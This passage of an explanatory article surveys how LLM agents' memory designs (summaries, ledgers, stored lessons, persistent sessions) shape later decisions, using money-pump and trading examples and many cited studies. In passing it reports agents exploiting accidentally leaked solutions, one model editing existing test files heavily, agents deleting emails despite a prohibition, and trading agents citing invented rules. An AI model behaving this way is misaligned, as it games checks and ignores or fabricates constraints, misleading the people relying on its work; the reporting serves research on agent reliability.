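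This register would not have helped the print trader, because the refused offers and the reason for waiting were not instructions from the user. A register for trading would also have to cover the agent's own decisions.

When Wang and colleagues pinned the email constraint by restating it after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* found a similar problem without summarization. Across 12 models, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. "Never swap back to A" is a prohibition, so a developer may need to enforce it in software as well as state it in text.

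The third option is an **exact ledger**, a database outside the conversation. Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact there under a subject and a property, such as "retry limit". Summarizing the conversation can't alter these entries, and all 20 constraints survived. The model still has to find the right entry, and its lookups succeeded only 80% of the time when users phrased questions unusually.

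Saving an agent's full history is not enough if the agent uses it poorly. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve on ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

| Method | Constraints kept in tests | Refused offers | Losing streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 17% on average in ConPACT | Kept only if the summary mentions them | Visible only if the summary mentions it |
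| Last five turns only | Almost none of those stated at the start | Kept for five turns | Visible for five turns |
| Summary with a pinned register | 90% to 95% in ConPACT | Kept if the register covers the agent's decisions | Hidden if both texts omit it |
| Summary with an exact ledger | 100% of Zahn and Chana's 20 | Kept if the software records declined offers | Visible only if the agent looks it up or the prompt includes it |

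A trader's ledger can avoid most lookup problems. The trading software already handles each offer, so it can record the terms, the decision and the fee without relying on the model. It can then find the best terms the agent has refused for each print and add those two lines to every prompt. The model would have to record its own reason for a plan, ideally when it makes the plan. The fees and lost bets can stay in the ledger, where an auditor can check them without the agent seeing them before its next bet.

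## What do stored lessons and files carry into later decisions?

A ledger holds facts, such as the fee on a trade. Many agents also store lessons, which are advice that the model writes after one task and reads before later ones. A lesson can keep an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can also lead the agent to form a habit based on one unlucky result. Scripts and other files left over from earlier tasks can have the same effect.

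### How one event becomes a rule

ReasoningBank, a memory method from 2025, shows the usual loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the software records its actions and the result.
2. A model reads the record and writes up to three lessons. It follows one set of instructions if the task succeeded and another if it failed.
3. The software stores the lessons.
4. When a similar task arrives, the software finds the most relevant lessons and adds them to the prompt.
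5. The agent acts with those lessons in view, and the record of what it did goes through the same steps.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chance event affected an agent's later decisions through a saved lesson. The agent had to find the distance between places on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When the site failed, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula afterwards.

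A made-up example shows how quickly such rules can build up. Suppose a good tool fails in 15% of runs through bad luck, and one failure in ten produces a lesson against the tool that the agent then follows for good. Each run has a 1.5% chance of starting the rule, so the chance that the agent has adopted it after 100 runs is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

An agent that follows a stored lesson to avoid a tool never gets the successful results that might show the lesson is wrong. A lesson that wrongly favours a tool is easier to correct, because the agent keeps using the tool and encounters its failures.

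### Lessons written from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured one pass through the loop using 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, a gap wide enough that one more result could not change which tool had the better record.

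For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, then assigned that run a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from the run using ReasoningBank's instructions, slightly adapted for the tasks. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It could see the full log, the previous run's result and one memory item. Eleven models from eight companies gave 90,084 valid answers.

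The table shows how often the fresh session chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Memory item | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant note | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |

The study's main measure compares how much the previous result mattered with a matching lesson and with an irrelevant note:

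(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The lesson gave the reader no new evidence, because the prompt already contained the log and the report of the failure. The lesson did almost no harm when the previous run had succeeded, so the effect required both the lesson and a reported failure. The experiment can't show whether the advice itself caused the change. Seeing the failure mentioned twice might have been enough, and the experiment didn't test this by repeating the failure as a plain fact, without advice.

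In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Only the smaller figure measures clear mistakes, because without the statement, a reader of the log could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken.

Good luck had much less influence. After the worse tool happened to succeed, readers chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests a possible reason but did not test it. ReasoningBank's instructions for failures require the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong.

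Some lessons were sensible advice that a later session misapplied. After one failure, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. The next session took this as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and advised staying with the better tool. The session that read this lesson did so.

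### Differences between models and two partial remedies

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences with instructions to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures, and included the option to say that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of readers who chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

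| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
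| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all the models, the first change lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5% and the second lowered it to 3.1%. Neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The second changed two things at once, so it is unclear which mattered. Both might also stop an agent from learning from a failure that really means a tool has broken. The experiment included no such failures, so it couldn't test this.

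Other sessions received an instruction to use the worse tool first, with no reason given. Kimi K3 did not follow it in any of its 1,024 answers, yet its own lessons led it to use the worse tool in one case in eight. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions would have missed the errors caused by the agent's own lessons.

The experiment covers a single lesson that a model reads once. The model also had an accurate log to check the lesson against, which a working agent might lack, and only had to name a tool. Many lessons accumulating over months could have a larger or smaller effect. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them.

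### Agents copy what they retrieve

The risk remains when an agent stores complete records instead of lessons. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent's output resembled its old output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to copy the error, and the copy may then be stored in memory as another example.

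The researchers compared four rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The table shows success rates.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

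Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The strictest rule for what to store worked best, but it required knowing the correct answers. A trading agent can check whether a payment arrived, but not which of two prints its owner should prefer.

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how it can return:

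old rule → actions that follow it → record of those actions → new rule with the same error

Deleting an old rule leaves the record behind, and a model may infer the rule from it again. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this. Their alternative keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

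Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. An agent that retrieved its own past records did better than one without memory in all nine combinations. ExpeL, an older method that stores written insights, was less dependable. On simulated household tasks, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70% to 88% but lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 29% to 7%.

### When the order of tasks matters

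Two agents can do the same tasks and still end up with different memories. Write *M* for the memory, *x*₁ and *x*₂ for two experiences, and *U* for the update after each one. In general,

*U*(*U*(*M*, *x*₁), *x*₂) ≠ *U*(*U*(*M*, *x*₂), *x*₁),

because the first lesson affects how the agent handles the second task and what it learns from it. This is path dependence, where the result depends on the route as well as on the events along it.

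A simple count of successes and failures avoids part of the problem, since three successes and one failure give the same count in any order. But order matters again if the agent uses the count to decide what to try, because an agent that drops a tool after two early failures never collects the results that would have corrected the count.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of task order on WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks. GPT-5-mini completed 54.8% of them without memory. With ReasoningBank as its memory and the tasks in the benchmark's usual order, it completed 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent completed 4.5 percentage points fewer with memory than without it. The usual order begins with easy tasks. Without memory, the agent completed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150.

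Some of the stored lessons were useless because the model writing them had too little information about what the agent could do. The lessons included advice to send commands directly to a website's software, although the agent could only use a browser. They also included advice to ask the user for confirmation when no user could reply, which could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. Giving the model better information about the tasks and the browser recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders.

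Memory also made results vary more between repeated runs of the same tasks in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs rose from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

Some methods are less sensitive to task order. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), accuracy on household tasks ranged from 38.0% to 42.4% depending on the order, but the best memory setting beat having no memory in every order. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports success rates between 57.5% and 63.8% over four shuffled orders. A comparison agent without that memory system, tested in one order, scored 56.2%.

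Task order can still decide which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) presents the same five learning tasks in three orders, and a different method ranks first in each. One remedy is to check each memory update before saving it. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), a controller that could reject proposed changes improved accuracy and reduced the variation between orders.

### The same tasks without a reset

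A long session keeps more than lessons. Froger and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything it keeps by giving three models the same tasks in fresh sessions and in persistent ones, where the conversation and files carried over. They ran each smartphone task five times and each software repair three times.

They report both mean success, the average success rate over all runs, and all-run success, the share of tasks that the agent completes in every run. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task also has a mean of 50%, but its chance of solving a given task in three runs out of three is only 12.5%.

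The table shows the change in percentage points from fresh to persistent sessions. Search tasks require finding information on the simulated smartphone, and execution tasks require making changes to it.

| Model | Search: mean | Search: all-run | Execution: mean | Execution: all-run | Repairs: mean | Repairs: all-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −6.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
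| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | +5.0 | −2.7 | −13.7 | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 | −16.3 | −6.3 | −8.4 | −6.1 | −10.7 |

All-run success fell in eight of the nine cases, even where the mean hardly moved. The agents became less dependable, but few tasks became impossible, since the share that each model solved at least once stayed about the same. Some of the drop probably occurred because two runs of the tenth task in persistent sessions follow different histories, whereas every run of a task in fresh sessions starts from the same text.

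All three models did less work in persistent sessions, writing 20% to 60% less text. On the smartphone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. On the repairs, the models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files and began editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost little mean accuracy, perhaps because they had already read the code during earlier repairs. DeepSeek made broad changes early and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

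Scripts that carried over also affected results. The contacts script that stopped at 130 entries was one of many with a fixed limit. Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 task runs in which a script fetched records in batches. The agent succeeded in 77.2% of runs when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% when the script checked that it had retrieved every record. Differences between tasks and models may explain part of this gap. Still, adding this check lets an agent reuse a script without keeping its limit.

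A setup error in a pilot run showed how quickly agents can carry a discovery into later tasks. Froger and colleagues had accidentally left the correct solutions in the hidden history of the code. Agents in persistent sessions found them during the early tasks and were solving everything by the third task. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions, where each reset erased what the agent had found. The researchers left this run out of their results.

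Enlarging the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens made matters worse on the repair tasks. The models kept nearly all of their history, and their mean success fell below the fresh-session level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. On the smartphone tasks, a window of only 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and lowered success by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions. Two of the models also wrote more in persistent sessions than in fresh ones, because they had to recreate material that the summaries had dropped.

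### Training in persistent sessions

Most agents are trained on tasks that each begin in a fresh session, so they get no practice in working with what they left behind in earlier sessions. Froger and colleagues took a different approach with Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Each round began with a saved session containing about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, much of it unsuccessful. The model then did six more tasks without a reset. If *r*(*i*) is its score on task *i*, the reward for the first five tasks was

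*R*(*i*) = 0.85 × *r*(*i*) + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks).

For the sixth task, only its own score counted. The second term rewards the model for leaving the session in a state that helps with later tasks.

The table shows mean success on the software repairs after different kinds of training on the same 9,600 tasks, none of which involved software.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Persistent sessions |
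|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| One task at a time, from a fresh session | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| One task at a time, after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, from a fresh session | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row, after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Adding the series of six tasks raised accuracy only slightly, but it cut the amount of text the model wrote by 21% to 41%. The fully trained model also went back to checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per repair on testing in persistent sessions, compared with 1.1 before training.

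Dependability improved on the smartphone tasks too. The gap in all-run success between fresh and persistent sessions shrank from 12.5 to 3.1 points for search and from 6.3 to 1.0 for execution. These results come from one model and one fixed task order. They suggest that developers can train agents to handle accumulated history better, but not that training removes path dependence.

### When reuse is worth the risk

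Persistent memory saves an agent from repeating work and lets it adapt to its user. But Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may turn one success into a skill and reuse it where it no longer fits. Reuse is safest when the agent can easily check the old result, for example by counting the contacts again. It is riskier when following a lesson stops the agent from gathering evidence that the lesson is wrong.

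Lessons about preferences are especially hard to check. Suppose an agent picks print B by chance, notes that its owner likes B, and reads this note before the next choice. Each time the agent picks B again, the note seems better supported, even if the owner has no preference.

Memory can also make an agent look more consistent by narrowing what it does. *MemBubble* (2026) compares answers from six models with and without five kinds of stored memory. Memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25% on average. With memory, all of a model's answers to a prompt were essentially the same in about 34% of cases, compared with 6% without it. A developer can't tell from repeated choices alone whether such an agent has found the right answer or settled on an early one.

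### One model, two agents

Two copies of a model with different memories may behave like different agents. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping memories between agents in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Their 50 agents ran on the same model and talked freely on three simulated social platforms. Each had a written persona and kept its own notes. When an agent received another's memories, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Swapping personas had a slightly smaller effect.

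The weights were the same throughout, so the text alone changed how the agents tended to act. The experiment measured social behaviour, not trades. The agents began with different personas, so chance was not the only reason their memories differed. Two trading agents that started out identical might diverge less.

Whether to count such copies as one agent or two depends on why we are counting. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix an internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or 18. They argue that the law should look for lasting units with coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it affects that agent's goals. Copies of one model don't necessarily form such a unit, since they can pursue competing goals.

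Philosophers ask a related question about what counts as one individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes David Chalmers's view that the individual is a thread, a series of running copies, each taking over the conversation from the one before. He rejects the idea that the model itself is the individual, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. On the thread view, two copies with separate conversations are two individuals. It is less clear how to count separate conversations that read and write the same notes.

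Two copies of an agent can look inconsistent if we count them as one agent, but merely in disagreement if we count them as two. Suppose a firm runs two copies on one trading account that holds print B. The first copy's notes favour print A, so it pays $20 to swap B for A. The second copy's notes favour B, so it pays $20 to swap back. The account again holds B but has lost $40, as it might in a money pump, although neither copy has cyclic preferences. Counted as one agent, the copies have reversed a preference at a cost. The firm could prevent the loss by giving both copies the same record of refused offers, because Thornley's rule would then forbid the second copy from taking back B on worse terms than those on which the first gave it up.

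## How would the same trader fare against each design?

A fair comparison of the four memory designs keeps the agent, the trader and the offers the same and changes only the agent's record. The example below is invented, so its results follow from its assumptions and do not predict what a real model would do.

### Ten sessions with one trader

As in the three-trade pump, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it starts with A. The trader visits for ten sessions and makes three offers in each, each time offering the item that the agent prefers to the one it holds. If the agent refuses, the trader repeats the offer. Each swap costs $1, and each preferred item is worth the extra dollar to the agent. That last assumption can fail. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that a dollar may be too much and that arbitrarily small payments may not exist.

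The fresh-context agent sees only its current holding and the offer. The other three agents follow a rule never to buy back an item they remember having held. The summarized agent's software writes a summary after every second session, keeping the current holding but dropping the list of past ones.

| Session | Fresh context | Episodic reset | Summarization | Lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
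| 1 | A to C to B to A: $3 | A to C to B, refuses A: $2 | A to C to B, refuses A: $2 | A to C to B, refuses A: $2 |
| 2 | A to C to B to A: $3 | B to A to C, refuses B: $2 | Refuses A: $0 | Refuses A: $0 |
| 3 | A to C to B to A: $3 | C to B to A, refuses C: $2 | B to A to C, refuses B: $2 | Refuses A: $0 |
| 4 | A to C to B to A: $3 | A to C to B, refuses A: $2 | Refuses B: $0 | Refuses A: $0 |
| 5 to 10 | $18 | $12 | $6 | $0 |
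| Total | $30 | $20 | $10 | $2 |

An agent with the rule pays $2 each time its record starts empty, which happens ten times with the reset, five times with the summaries and once with the lasting record.

An agent needs both memory and the refusal rule to avoid losing the $30. Without the rule, the agent with the lasting record would also lose it all. It could read that it had already paid $29 and still pay the last dollar, because it prefers the new item to the old one. The rule alone wouldn't help the fresh-context agent, which remembers no earlier holding.

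The rule is cruder than Thornley's, which forbids choosing anything worse than an option the agent has turned down. Thornley's guarantee assumes transitive preferences, but this agent's preferences are cyclic. Suppose the agent swapped A for C and then refused B. If the trader offered B again, Thornley's rule would forbid both taking B and keeping C, because B is worse than A, which the agent gave up, and C is worse than B, which it refused.

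Even the $2 result is poor, because the agent ends with B when it prefers A and could have kept A for free. The refusal rule limits the loss but doesn't change the agent's preferences.

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* gives a reason to expect such cycles in models that answer each question separately. As in Chawla and colleagues' explanation, a model that draws on several rankings can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, even though each ranking is consistent. The argument assumes that the model spreads its probability over enough different rankings, so it doesn't show how common cycles are in practice.

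Goldstein accepts that a single running conversation removes the barrier in principle, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit them, which resembles resolute choice. But the model has to use those answers, as the refusal rule does, and a transcript doesn't guarantee that it will. Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. In the ten-session case, this would work much better against the fresh-context agent than the one with a lasting record and the rule.

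### When a longer record costs more

The ranking of the designs depends on the details of the case. In the first variation, the agent has foresight instead of the refusal rule. Each prompt lists the session's three offers, which the trader makes once each in a fixed order: C for A, B for C and A for B. The agent swaps A for C, sees that accepting B would lead it back to A, and stops. It keeps C in every later session for the same reason. It pays $1 in total under all four designs, because the prompt contains all the information it needs.

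Foresight doesn't help if the trader repeats refused offers, as in the original case. Suppose the agent holds A with two offers left. If it refuses now, it will accept the last offer and end with C for $1. If it accepts now, it will end with B for $2, which it prefers. With three offers left, it will end with B for $2 if it refuses and A for $3 if it accepts, and it again prefers the result of accepting. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so without the refusal rule the agent pays all $30 under every design.

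Next, suppose that the **trader knows more than the agent**. This agent has consistent preferences and buys one print per session from a dealer. It pays $2 to have each print inspected unless it remembers three honest sales. The dealer knows that the tenth print is a forgery, which would cost the agent $40. The agents that forget inspect all ten prints for $20 and catch the forgery. The agent with the lasting record pays $6 for three inspections, then trusts the dealer and loses $46 in total. If the dealer had been honest throughout, the lasting record would have saved the agent $14.

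This loss is not evidence of irrational preferences. Exploitation is such evidence when the clever bookie, in the philosopher Rabinowicz's words, "doesn't know more than the agent herself".

The lasting record also does badly when values really change. One example is the earlier agent with the cycle and the refusal rule. Before the sixth session, a museum offers to buy A, which makes A worth $40 more to the agent than either other item. Every later prompt mentions the offer, and the trader keeps proposing the same swaps.

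- The fresh-context agent has paid $15 and holds A, which it now keeps.
- The agent with the reset has paid $10 and holds C. It pays $2 more to reach A by way of B.
- The summarized agent has paid $6 and holds A.
- The agent with the lasting record has paid $2 and holds B. It refuses A because it once held it, and misses the $40.

A better rule would let the agent buy an item back if it has learned something new about the item's value. The record would then have to include the circumstances in which the agent gave the item up, and stored notes often lose such details. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the three note-writing models changed the first form to the second, which drops the hint that the job may be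 temporary. They never made the opposite change. When GLM-5.2 read the notes, it acted without asking the user on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Other models that read the notes showed a smaller gap, no gap or the reverse.

Finally, suppose **a stored record is false**. In each session, the trader sells a voucher worth $5 for $1. At the start of the first session, a note reading "vouchers are worthless" enters the agent's record. A model might write such a note itself after one unlucky result. The fresh-context agent never reads the note and makes $4 in each of the ten sessions. The other agents refuse to buy while they have the note, which lasts one session with the reset, two with the summaries and all ten with the lasting record.

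False records can also save money. If the agent with cyclic preferences wrongly believed it had already held C, it would refuse the first swap and keep A without paying anything.

The table gives each agent's net gain or loss in dollars.

| Design | Cycle, with refusal rule | Foresight, fixed offers | Forged print | A gains $40 in value | False note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | −30 | −1 | −20 | +25 | +40 |
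| Episodic reset | −20 | −1 | −20 | +28 | +36 |
| Summarization | −10 | −1 | −20 | +34 | +32 |
| Lasting record | −2 | −1 | −46 | −2 | 0 |

The lasting record is best in the first case and worst in the last three. The false note reverses the original order completely.

### Predictable timing in trading agents

Real trading agents rarely face a trader who offers them A, B and C in turn, and are more likely to lose money to someone who can predict when they will buy and sell. In *RetailAgent*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this predictability. A model saw the recent price history of an unnamed stock and whatever information about its own state the experiment allowed. It then chose whether to hold the stock or stay out for the next interval, and repeated this through the day.

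The researchers compared the stock's returns while the agent held it with its returns while the agent stayed out. They adjusted for how often the agent held the stock overall, because an agent that holds a falling stock all day will lose money without having timed anything badly. Timing was persistently poor across model families, time horizons and types of input. The timing effect shrank substantially when the researchers shuffled the agent's saved decisions, so it depended on when the agent held the stock.

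Some agents could also read notes they had written themselves. These agents stuck to one policy for longer. When they held the stock on some days and stayed out on others, their timing was worse than that of agents without notes. This is the best evidence so far that an agent's own notes can make its trading more predictable and less profitable.

No opponent traded against the agents, so this is not evidence that anyone exploited them. Zhang and colleagues leave open how another participant could respond to the agents' pattern. Poor timing also doesn't require cyclic preferences, since an agent that buys after every rise will time its trades badly whenever rises tend to reverse.

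### 3,505 agents with real money

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded real ETH, a cryptocurrency, for 12 memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies). Users supplied the money and set a strategy, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

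About every five minutes, the software built a new prompt for each agent, and the model had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The prompt listed the agent's holdings, average purchase prices, paper gains or losses, current instructions and recent actions. This design was a fresh context with a short record added. Barton and colleagues avoided a larger memory because the market and the user's instructions changed over time, so retrieving older text often made the model more likely to invent things.

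The prompt also told the agent to wait about 40 minutes after selling a token before buying it back, unless the user's instructions called for the trade. Each swap cost 2.3%, so ten round trips from ETH into a token and back would use up about 37% of the money even if prices didn't change. If the waiting period were the only limit, the agent could make those ten trips in about seven hours, but the prompt also told it not to repeat a round trip without a new reason.

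In tests before launch, agents cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell, a problem similar to the false note in the voucher example. Barton and colleagues cut this to 3% by removing law-like wording, forbidding invented rules and telling the model that its past decisions were context rather than precedent. They made these changes together, so the result can't show how much of the problem came from memory. They warn, however, that an agent can keep paying fees while its memory reinforces a rule it made up.

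The agents were also predictable as a group. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. They could not communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Someone who predicted this could have bought first and sold to them. Barton and colleagues don't report anyone doing so, and they don't isolate the cause of the rush.

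The event can't show which memory design protects an agent from exploitation, because every agent had the same design. Losses and fees alone are not enough to identify a money pump. An agent that sold a token and bought it back may have had a good reason, since prices changed between the two trades. The researchers kept the prompt, holdings and outcome for every decision, so they could search these logs for agents that paid to return to an earlier position while prices hardly moved.

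*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) compares a second group of agents, which users configured themselves, with human retail traders. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the humans on 50%. The agents had lost $217,000 overall. This suggests they traded badly, but even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can trade badly.

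### Matched accounts with and without memory

Among trading studies, *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing memory designs. It gave five models simulated accounts in live stock and cryptocurrency markets for 30 days. Each model made decisions every four hours and kept its holdings from one decision to the next. In one version, the model could also store lessons and look them up later.

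| Model | Memories stored | Change in return with memory, in percentage points | Reduction in tail loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | −1.46 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | +1.90 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | −1.32 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +2.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | −6.50 | 0.38 |

Tail loss, which measures how bad an account's worst periods were, fell for every model, while returns rose for only two. Luck has a large effect on a single month's results, especially returns. The number of stored memories is also a poor measure of their value. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times and kept reusing its one general rule.

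Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models followed strict trading limits, which is relevant to the refusal rule. The share of decisions that complied ranged from 61.3% for Qwen3-Max to 88.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke a limit because they miscalculated how much of an asset they would own after a trade.

After its first two swaps, the refusal rule would forbid the agent with the lasting record from accepting any of the 28 remaining offers. If it broke the rule at Gemini's rate, it would accept about three of them and lose about $5 in total. At Qwen's rate, it would lose about $13, more than the summarized agent loses if it follows the rule perfectly. A refusal rule is simpler than a limit on holdings, so a model might follow it more reliably. The trading software could also enforce it.

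### The nearest tests of exploitation

No published experiment appears to have offered language-model agents the same money pump under different memory designs. Andrews (2026) cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who found that models' cyclic choices and inconsistent probabilities made them directly exploitable. *TraderBench*, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, tests trading agents against market manipulation, but it scores returns and risk rather than the consistency of their choices.

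The closest measurement concerns bets instead of swaps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be certain of winning at those odds. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. One model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two combined, although the separate chances add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could buy the two separate bets from the model, sell it the combined bet, and make the same profit whatever the return.

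In the main test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about each stock, each in a separate session. The trader's guaranteed profit averaged about 21 cents for every $100 staked. When the model answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit almost disappeared. Random variation explains little of the difference, because 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent of the 15 models tested in separate sessions, with a guaranteed profit for the trader of nearly $20 per $100 staked.

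This supports Goldstein's point that seeing related questions together can remove inconsistencies. But the single prompt showed the model every question before it answered any, whereas an agent with memory sees only the earlier ones. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing questions together more than the effect of memory. It also involved no actual bets, so Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit as a measure of inconsistency.

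### A direct test

A researcher could adapt the ten-session case into an experiment with five steps.

1. **Find cycles.** *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a suitable method, which asks a model to choose between every pair of options and then searches the results for loops. The researcher should repeat each question in fresh contexts and in both orders, and keep only cycles in which the model makes each choice at least 90% of the time. The fee should be low enough that the model still accepts each swap that often. Sets of options without a cycle would serve as controls.

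2. **Match the offers.** One program plays the trader for every agent, with the same wording and fee. Stakes must be the same too, because a larger stake produces a larger loss from the same inconsistency, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes for Dutch books. The fee should also appear in the same place in every prompt. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the model's reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Prompts should omit the cash balance, since a falling balance would reveal earlier payments.

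3. **Vary the memory and the rule separately.** Each of the four designs runs with and without the refusal rule, which makes eight groups. A further control adds neutral text as long as the transcript.

4. **Set a noise baseline.** Fresh calls show how often the model accepts each swap when it can't see the past. If it accepts every swap 90% of the time, it will pay $27 on average over 30 offers at $1 each. Agents with a record but no rule should also pay about $27 if the record has no effect.

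5. **Measure the loss.** Total fees overstate exploitation, because an agent that stops partway has at least paid for an item it preferred. A stricter measure counts only the fees for complete circles. In the ten-session case, this comes to $30 for the fresh context, $18 for the reset, $9 for the summaries and nothing for the lasting record.

With 100 runs per group, the eight groups would require 24,000 decisions from each model. Chance would typically move the fresh-context average by about 16 cents, so a difference of a dollar between groups would be easy to detect.

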